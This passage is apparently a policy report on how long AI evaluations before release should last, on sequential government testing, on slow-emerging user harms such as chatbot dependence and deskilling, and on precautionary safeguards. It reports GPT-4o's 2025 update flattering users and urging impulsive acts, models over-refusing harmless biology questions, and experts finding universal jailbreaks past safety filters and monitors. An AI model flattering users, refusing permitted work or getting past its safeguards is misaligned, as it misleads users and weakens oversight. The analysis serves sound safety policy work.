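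Once everything is ready, the length of the review depends mostly on the size of the effect the developer wants to detect. A trial needs about 150 people to tell a 5% success rate from a 20% one, and they can all fit into one laboratory at the same time. To tell 5% from 10%, it needs 860 people, who would have to come in six groups, one after another. The trial would then last 48 weeks, and the decision would take a year despite all the preparation.

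Few official documents mention human uplift testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found it only twice in its sample, in the EU's code of practice and in the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 approach to evaluations.

### The periods in existing rules

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a chapter on safety and security, which developers of the most capable models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.

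The 20 days therefore illustrate a broader duty. A developer could argue for less time if the test is familiar, or evaluators for more if a trial takes eight weeks. The period covers the work of internal and external evaluators, but not the developer's judgement of the risk. In the schedule for a large gain in capability, the evaluators' part takes 21 days, so the EU's figure is about right for that case.

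The wording leaves an important gap because designing a test counts towards the period. A developer might claim that its evaluators used half of the 20 business days before the final model existed, leaving them only two weeks with the model itself. However, the signatories also agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce the risks, and that should count against such a reading.

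Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The three conditions for this exception in METR's example framework come from the code and cover new ways for the harm to happen, test scores and other known changes. The exception applies to each risk separately, so if an update improves only a model's hacking, the signatory could skip outside tests for biology but not for cyberattacks.

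The older model in this comparison must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the EU published the chapter in July 2025. This limits gradual drift. Suppose each of five updates scores two points higher than the one before, and the tests can only detect a gain of more than four points. A developer that compares each update with its predecessor never detects a change, although the last version is ten points above the original, while one that keeps comparing with the original detects it at the third update. If the older model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another suitable model or carry out the assessments it skipped.

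The second exception is for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must have searched early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and they must take the missing evidence into account when they judge the risk. A developer that opened the call only when the model was ready would need four weeks for the search and another four for the tests.

The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts, and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

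Outside evaluators have written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for their work. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, SecureBio and RAND, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). miclchen quotes the standard as saying that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation of a "substantially novel" system. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the standard is for third-party evaluations of developers' systems, so it does not cover a company's own tests.

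AEF-1's match with the EU's figure is weaker support than it looks, because evaluators benefit from longer access and may have adopted the EU's number. The version of AEF-1 cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates from December 2025, five months after the EU's code. However, the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.

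The United States chose a maximum of 30 days for the government's access to certain models. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give this access. President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. The framework covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency identifies with the help of classified tests. This part of the order cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence.

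The 30 days are the period before the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Some summaries, including Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, describe the review as taking place before public release, which may come later than the release to partners.

| Rule | Period | Whose work | Before what |
|---|---|---|---|
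| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days, as an example | Evaluation teams inside and outside the company | Sale or other supply in the EU |
| AEF-1 | At least 20 business days, often, for substantially novel systems | Outside evaluators | Not stated in the quoted passage |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | US government | Release to trusted partners |

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, so the American maximum is about as long as the European example. A developer can give the US government three days of access and still comply with the order, but it would have trouble defending under the EU's code a decision to give its evaluators only three days for a new and powerful model.

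An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Taft reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness.

The choice between these numbers determines how much of the assessment evaluators can finish. Fourteen days contain ten working days. On the schedule for a large gain in capability, evaluators could finish the automated tests and two cycles of elicitation in that time, with one day left, but they would not have done a long agent run. Thirty days would cover most of that schedule. Ninety days would have been enough even for a prepared human trial, although the government's review concerns cyber capabilities, which a laboratory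 trial would not help assess.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify potential risks, and that developers can decline to take part. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), policy consultant De Mooy points out that nobody outside knows when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they end. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy mentions a two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 and a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order, which surprised the company's customers.

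Later American measures have not filled this gap. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The companies have since promised to set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a December report from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. An independent committee is to meet by January 31, 2027. These are deadlines for appointing people, and the report mentions no minimum time for testing a model.

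### Governments that test one after another

Several evaluators can test a model at the same time. The review then lasts as long as the slowest of them needs. If each has to wait for the one before, their times add up:

T(parallel) = max(w₁, w₂, …)

T(in sequence) = w₁ + w₂ + …

Here each w is the time one evaluator needs.

In September 2026 it looked as if British testing would start only after American testing had finished. Koopman (2026) reported in the City AM article *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with allies.

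Politico broke the story, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and UK government officials played down its effect, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The order of testing lasted only a few weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters.

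If the US government had used its full 30 days and the British institute had then taken eight days, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5, the two reviews would have lasted 38 days instead of 30. If the British tests had taken 20 business days, the total would have been 58 days. If the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science each reviewed a model for four weeks in turn, the model would wait 40 weeks.

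In practice the developer may keep its release date and shorten the second review. Koopman reports that Anthropic at first made Claude Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations and did not give it to the British institute. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before release, so the request did not end all of its early access.

Repairs make testing in sequence even slower. If the second government finds a jailbreak and the developer changes a filter in response, the first government's safeguard results may no longer hold, and its testers have to test again. If both governments test at the same time, the developer can fix the problems they find together and ask for one round of retests.

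There is a reasonable case for giving one government a head start of days on the most dangerous models, long enough to find the worst problems. A model that can find unknown security flaws is itself a security risk, and limiting early access to fewer people reduces the chance of a leak. The government with the most critical systems exposed may also want to repair them before anyone else learns what the model can do. But the second government does not need to wait until the first has completed every test. Later testers could also save time by building on earlier results if they were allowed to see them, though American testing relies partly on classified benchmarks, which makes sharing results harder.

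### Whether to fix the length of a review

Delaying a release leaves users without a better model, and the developer loses part of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. For cyber capabilities, the delay also affects safety, because defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. This is partly why Executive Order 14409 provides for early access by trusted partners.

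In principle, one more day of testing is worthwhile as long as

q × H > c

where q is the chance that the day reveals a serious problem, H is the harm that the developer would then prevent, and c is the cost of a day's delay. Suppose c is $10 million, H is $2 billion and q starts at 1%. The first day is then worth $20 million. If q halves every week, testing is worth its cost for one week. If q stays at 1% because evaluators keep improving their tests, they should continue for as long as that lasts.

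These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well. But the formula shows why developers and the public can disagree about the same review. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the first day of review is worth $2 million to it, and it would release the model at once.

The main argument for a fixed minimum is that much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, while delay mainly hurts the company and its customers. A minimum for everyone would also keep a careful developer from losing ground to its rivals. It would strengthen outside evaluators' position, since they now depend on the developer's goodwill for access. A 20-day minimum is also easier to check than a requirement for "adequate" time, which is open to endless dispute.

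Charnock and colleagues also argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. They base this judgement on published evaluations and other literature, and no experiment has compared a two-week review with a four-week one on the same model. Their judgement fits the schedule above, in which a two-week review would end before the long agent runs begin.

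However, applying the minimum to every release would do harm. A developer that finds a flaw in its safeguards should be able to retrain the model and release the repaired version within days. Requiring a four-week wait for every update would leave the flaw in place longer and give developers a reason to combine many small changes into one large release that is harder to assess. Four weeks also doesn't guarantee a good review, because an evaluator can spend most of that time on a broken checkpoint or waiting for a shared connection.

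Setting the window by the size of the change avoids the problem with small updates. Suppose one update in ten turns out to be a large step and needs a further 20 working days. The average review then takes

5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7 working days

compared with 20 for a rule that treats all updates alike, and the tenth update still gets its full assessment. AEF-1 takes this approach by limiting its figure to substantially novel systems. Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for the depth of access. For a minor update, outside evaluators might only send questions and read the answers, while a model with a step change in ability might justify full access to its internal workings.

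The change is hard to measure. The amount of extra training is a poor guide, because a short phase of training or better agent software can add much ability. Test scores are a better guide, but only while the tests still distinguish between the models. The EU's code reduces this problem by requiring state-of-the-art light tests and a wide enough safety margin. But it still leaves the first classification to the developer, which avoids an outside evaluation if it concludes that little has changed.

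The industry prefers more freedom than a fixed review window would allow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends "fit-for-purpose" outside assessments "where appropriate". The best argument for this view is that the length of a review is a poor measure of the evidence it produces. A team that has prepared for months can learn more in one week than an unprepared team in four. METR's six employees inside Anthropic, for example, could follow a model through its training and would need less time at the end. A fixed window before release would not account for that work, and it would not address the risks of a model that employees already use inside the company.

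A long window also gives developers time to change the model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that over 20 business days, the tested version may diverge too much from the released one. Developers could avoid this by keeping the model unchanged, but then they could not fix the problems testers find.

Without a set period, though, the release date determines how long evaluators get. UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 did not match any published estimate of how long a thorough evaluation takes. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the same model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. A flexible review length works well only if somebody can say the evidence is incomplete and delay the release until it is better.

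The most sensible rule is therefore a short review for small updates and a minimum of about 20 working days for large gains in capability, with more time when a particular test needs it. An outside evaluator should confirm which kind of release it is, which takes far less time than a full assessment. The review period should begin when evaluators have a working version of the release candidate, and pause if that version turns out to be faulty.

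De Mooy also proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government names a legal reason to restrict it. This would protect developers from open-ended delays, and it suits a government review whose criteria are secret. But automatic release gives a developer little reason to answer questions quickly or repair a faulty connection. If such delays don't count toward the maximum, the developer gains nothing by causing them.

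## Harms to users that appear only after months of use

Some harms build up with use and take longer to appear than any of these reviews last. A user may come to depend on a chatbot for company, or become more convinced of a delusion because the model keeps agreeing. A professional who lets AI do part of the job may lose the skill to do it alone. Other harms are so rare that a few hundred volunteers are unlikely to include a single case.

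A few of these harms depend on what millions of people do at once. If many people ask a chatbot the questions they used to ask friends and colleagues, those friends and colleagues also have fewer conversations, even if they never use AI themselves. A trial that compares individual users can miss this harm because people in its comparison group have fewer conversations too.

### What a four-week study can detect

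Suppose a model eventually harms some of its users, half of these cases appear within six months, and the risk stays constant for everyone not yet affected. The share of cases that appears within t weeks is then

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/26)

If the risk is constant and half the cases appear within six months, a four-week study, about as long as the EU code's 20 business days, would detect 10% of the cases. Twelve weeks would reveal 27% and a full year 75%. Assuming a constant risk overstates the share that short studies would detect, since dependence presumably takes time to develop. If the risk instead starts at zero and rises steadily with use, and half the cases still appear within six months, four weeks would reveal only 1.6%.

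Detecting rare harms also requires following many people. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects a share p of users, researchers have to follow about 3/p people for long enough that the harm has time to appear. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users, that is about 30,000 people. If only 10% of cases appear in the first four weeks, a four-week study needs about 300,000. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in the spring of 2025, so a harm this rare could still affect 50,000 people.

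One user's mental health crisis would not show that the model caused it, because people also have such crises without AI. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people would have had a crisis anyway and the model doubles that risk. A study would need about 235,000 people per group to tell the two rates apart, using the formula given earlier for uplift trials.

### Trials that assign people at random

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, so that they could attribute differences between groups to these conditions. They detected no significant effect of the conditions on loneliness, contact with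 real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The March 2025 version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did report effects of some conditions, so those effects are fragile at best.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. But this correlation may exist because lonelier people used the chatbot more. All nine groups used it, so the trial could not show how using a chatbot compares with not using one.

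A smaller trial did include people without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall effect on social health, but with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

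Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, for five to ten minutes every weekday. The team adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the high settings it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the low settings it was cold and formal.

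In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also reported more sadness each week when the conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A one-day trial would have recorded the high ratings and missed both trends. But most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so the figures may not reflect a steadily growing attachment.

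About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis. Relationship-seeking models had no discernible effect on mental or social health over the four weeks.

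In a parallel trial, 1,506 people each had a single conversation with an AI. A month later, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on participants' wish for AI companionship, whereas a month of regular use did increase it. This suggests that repetition matters, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

Researchers can also study people who have used AI for months by asking them to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 active ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small effect that would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference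 was 0.16 standard deviations. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some reported that they asked friends or colleagues for help instead during the break.

Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, but the size of the drop did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. That fits a harm that builds up over months, but early users may differ from later ones in other ways. The two-week group also felt more competent and autonomous, but only at the follow-up, so a study that ended with the break would have missed this.

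This design produces results in a few weeks, but it cannot test a product that nobody has used yet. Zhao and colleagues enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and those with the longer break may have expected to feel better.

### Studies that last a year

None of these trials exposed people to a chatbot for more than four weeks. The year-long studies follow people who choose how much they use AI, so they can show only correlations.

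Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory, with four surveys over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, greater chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Repeated surveys show which change came first, but they do not rule out a common cause, such as a divorce that leaves someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

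*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link among users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Those who kept up intense social use over about 12 months had lower well-being, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. But the researchers measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so the study can't establish which changed first.

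The study also shows how hard it is to keep participants for a year. Of the 1,182 users who answered the first survey, 439 (37%) answered the second. Users in distress may be especially likely to stop answering surveys. If 10% of those who stayed and 20% of those who left had come to serious harm, the true rate would be 16%, but the researchers would see 10%.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 people a year after they took part in a five-week experiment in 2024, which had found no rise in dependence. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI, such as escape or company, now had more problematic use, meaning use they found hard to control and that interfered with their lives. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. People who turned to AI to manage their feelings were at greater risk, even if their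 original motives had been practical. But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't tell whether it had increased.

Researchers can also build a comparison group after people have started using a product. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared what people wrote in the year before and the year after they first mentioned using an AI companion, and used statistical matching to estimate the effect. Users expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts after that first mention, but they also wrote with more focus on other people. Matching can account only for differences researchers can observe, and whatever made someone try a companion may also have affected their mood. In *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, Montag and Becker (2026) argue against looking for a single cause, since mental illness arises from many genetic and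 environmental factors.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine and concerns a specialised detection tool, a much narrower system than a frontier model. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after they had become familiar with it.

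The 95% confidence interval for this six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other changes between autumn and winter could still explain part of it, because the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous adenomas.

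The study also shows how the wrong comparison can hide a harm. The centres were in a larger trial that switched the AI on or off at random by date, and the same doctors worked on both kinds of day. If those doctors had become worse at working without AI, comparing the two kinds of day would miss the decline and make the AI look more helpful than it was. Detecting the decline requires results from before the AI was introduced, or from doctors who never use it.

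Most of the evidence on emotional harms and skills comes from these studies:

| Study | People | Length | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Effect of the kind of chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Effect of a companion chatbot against word games |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Effect of how a model relates to the user |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks, then 2 of follow-up | Effect of stopping |
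| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 | 12 months | Correlation |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 of 1,182 | About 12 months | Correlation |
| Suh and colleagues | 114 | About 12 months | Correlation |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors | 3 months before and 3 after | Change over time, cause uncertain |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests before release can also miss a problem that users notice within days. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

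OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a short trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

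OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days.

Running the same tests for longer would probably not have helped, because they did not measure the problem. How quickly a sycophancy test can be run depends on compute. OpenAI has since added one to its launch process and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. The study by Kirk and colleagues gives a reason to distrust such trials, since its participants liked relationship-seeking models most at the start.

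The quick withdrawal is a poor guide to how soon slower harms would be noticed. A user can recognise flattery in a single answer and complain the same day, but if a model slowly made its users lonelier, they might keep giving it good ratings and never connect their loneliness to it. Withdrawing a model after months of use can also cause harm, because people who have grown attached to an AI companion can feel distress or loss when it changes.

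### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to the model. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025, these rates would mean about 350,000 people in the first group and 750,000 in each of the others.

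Such crises are also too rare for ordinary trials to reveal much about them. At those rates, the 2,028 people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would include one or two with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about three with signs of suicidal planning. These are too few people to compare five versions of a model.

The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People who are already ill may turn to it for help, and the figures include no comparison with similar people who don't use it. The estimates also don't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%, but if they are different people each week, it is 7.8%.

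Such rare conversations are also hard to count. Suppose 0.07% of users have symptoms, and a detection system finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. The system would flag 0.16% of all users, more than twice the true share, and about six in ten of those flagged would have no symptoms. A rise from one month to the next could therefore come from a change in the detection system.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the model's answers and reported that inadequate responses fell by 65–80%. This figure measures what the model writes, and follow-up is needed to learn whether users were better off. OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance and mental health, but its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that they consist of deliberately difficult cases, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

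### What developers can learn before release

A developer can simulate a long relationship much faster than it would happen in real life. Suppose a user has 20 exchanges a day with a model for six months, or 3,600 in all. If another model plays the user and each exchange takes ten seconds, the simulation takes ten hours, and the developer can run a thousand of them in parallel.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that evaluators should look at how a conversation develops, because some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, often without any single message that would fail a test. Evaluators could check, for instance, whether a model that questions a strange belief on the first day still questions it after a month of friendly talk.

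These simulations measure the model's behavior but not its effects on users, such as lost sleep or neglected friendships. Simulated users also behave as their designers expect, and the designers may not know how a person on the edge of psychosis writes. Finding no harm in a simulation is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe, as it is in red-teaming.

Studies of earlier models can help interpret such results. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 existing models on how relationship-seeking their answers were, and compared them with the five versions of a model used in their trial. The typical 2025 model scored a little below the level at which users became most attached. A developer could score a new model the same way within hours to get a rough idea of its likely effect on users. But this estimate rests on one fairly small model, on conversations of five to ten minutes, and on the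 assumption that people will react to the new model as they did to that one.

Developers also know some warning signs to look for once people use the model. They can see in its logs how often people use it and for what purpose, and Suh and colleagues suggest watching for a shift from practical to emotional use. No one has shown that such a signal reliably identifies the users who will be harmed, so it can justify a closer look at a group of users but can't replace long-term follow-up.

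### Following users after release

To learn whether a model harms people over months, researchers need a comparison group. People who never use AI are a poor choice because they are unusual in other ways and increasingly scarce. A developer could instead pick users at random and give them a new feature six months later than everyone else. If the developer had 500 million users, a group of 1% would contain five million people, far more than the 235,000 in the example above.

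Such a trial would measure the effect of a single feature well, for example memory of past conversations. It would be less useful for measuring the effect of AI use as a whole, because people in the delayed group could use another company's model. They might also live or work with people who already have the feature. Researchers could reduce this problem by delaying the feature for whole towns or workplaces, but they would then need more people, because those who live or work together tend to be similar.

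The researchers also need data from both the developer and the users. Two weeks after the break in the study by Zhao and colleagues, people in the two-week group said they were using AI considerably less than the others. Their logs showed no significant difference, though only about half of the participants shared logs, and those who did may differ from the rest. Surveys alone can therefore mislead, but a developer's logs do not record whether someone has stopped seeing friends or gone to hospital.

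Outside researchers usually depend on such volunteers or on the developer's cooperation. Four of the eleven people who wrote up the MIT trial worked at OpenAI. Working with the developer gives a study expertise and data that outsiders lack, but also gives the company a say in research on its own product. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary from November 2026, calls for independent long-term research and open monitoring after release.

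The models also change while the study runs, as they did in the Active Site trial, and far more changes occur in a year than in eight weeks. GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about its first year. A leading model is usually replaced after seven weeks, so a participant who always uses the newest one would use about seven in a year.

A fixed model, like the one Kirk and colleagues used, would be badly out of date after a year, and keeping some users on it would raise an ethical problem if a newer version had better safeguards. It is more practical to record which version each person used and test every version for traits such as flattery and relationship-seeking. Researchers can then relate users' health to those traits, and their findings would still apply to later models with the same traits.

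## Deciding before the slow evidence is in

If a developer waited for every slow study, its models would be outdated by the time it released them. By the time a year-long study of users ends, about seven newer models have led the field, and even a well-prepared laboratory trial takes twelve weeks. Developers therefore decide whether to release a model without those results, and try to limit the damage if they are wrong.

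### Assuming the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it had crossed a danger threshold. The company's policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them if Anthropic had not yet established that a model was far enough below that threshold.

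Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, and some outside experts found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them and kept testing. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold.

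The AI group in the Active Site trial used Anthropic's newest models that summer, but waiting for the paper would have meant waiting until nine months after the release of Opus 4. The paper's main result was also too imprecise to justify removing the safeguards.

OpenAI made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, as "High" in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. In both cases OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

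A developer that adds safeguards as a precaution still needs some measurement of the model's capability. Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to establish that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4. This is easier when the model is far below the next threshold, because quick tests may be enough. OpenAI's highest rating is "Critical", and the company says a model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. For GPT-6 Astra, these included stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

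### Testing safeguards instead of capabilities

A developer that assumes the danger no longer has to prove that the model is harmless, but it has to show that the safeguards work. The chance that an attacker gets dangerous help is roughly

c × s

where c is the chance that the model can provide such help, and s is the chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards. If c is 30% and the model has no safeguards, the result is 30%. Safeguards that stop 95% of attackers lower it to 1.5%. If a trial later proves that the model is dangerous, c rises to 100% and the result to 5%. With good safeguards, a developer can therefore tolerate a lot of uncertainty about the model's abilities, provided it knows s.

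Automatic tests only partly measure the risk. On a deliberately difficult set of cases, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Missing a fifth of the cybersecurity cases may not be as serious as missing a fifth of attacks, because OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the system had a 20% chance of missing each dangerous exchange, independently of the others, an attacker would have about a 0.03% chance of getting five in a row past it.

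A universal jailbreak removes that protection. Finding out whether anyone can develop one requires the slow expert searches described earlier. UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round, so s was close to 100% for attackers who were as skilled as those experts and could see as much of the safeguards. The safeguards probably gave much more protection against other attackers.

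How much of this testing can happen early depends on how the safeguards work. Anthropic's main filters for Opus 4 are separate language models that read the prompts and answers, so the company could test them in a bounty programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Opus 4 came out. Some of OpenAI's newer filters read a model's internal activity, which differs between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes them for each model separately. This design may make the filters harder to evade, but it moves work into the review.

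Precaution also burdens legitimate users, because filters block some harmless requests. Developers can reduce this burden with practice. GPT-5.4 refused 30% of one set of harmless questions about advanced biology, GPT-5.5 refused 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1%. Across the same three models, the share of severe requests handled safely fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. These figures describe the models without their filters, but they suggest that a developer can go too far in removing unnecessary refusals.

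The burden of stricter safeguards also gives a developer a reason to finish the slow studies, which might show that the safeguards are unnecessary. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. If a company could not remove the stricter safeguards after adopting them, it would gain little from an expensive trial.

### Opening a model in stages

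A developer can also begin with a small group of users and widen access as evidence comes in. Suppose a failure harms one user in 10,000. If 1,000 people use the model in the first stage, 100,000 in the second and 100 million in the third, the expected numbers of cases are 0.1, 10 and 10,000. The developer would almost certainly discover the problem in the second stage, while it was still small.

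This works only for harms that appear quickly. If half the cases take more than six months to appear, as in the earlier example, the developer would expect to see about 0.5 cases in a two-week second stage instead of 10, and would have only a 40% chance of seeing any.

The first stage of GPT-5.6's release lasted 13 days, from June 26 to July 9, 2026. The US government had asked for it while the two sides worked out the details of the June executive order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In public, he called extensive safety testing a reasonable idea but objected to the government "picking the customers", according to a Reuters story on TechCentral.

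OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview was meant to show whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish their normal work. A small group of vetted partners can answer the second question much better than the first, because hardly any of them will behave like attackers.

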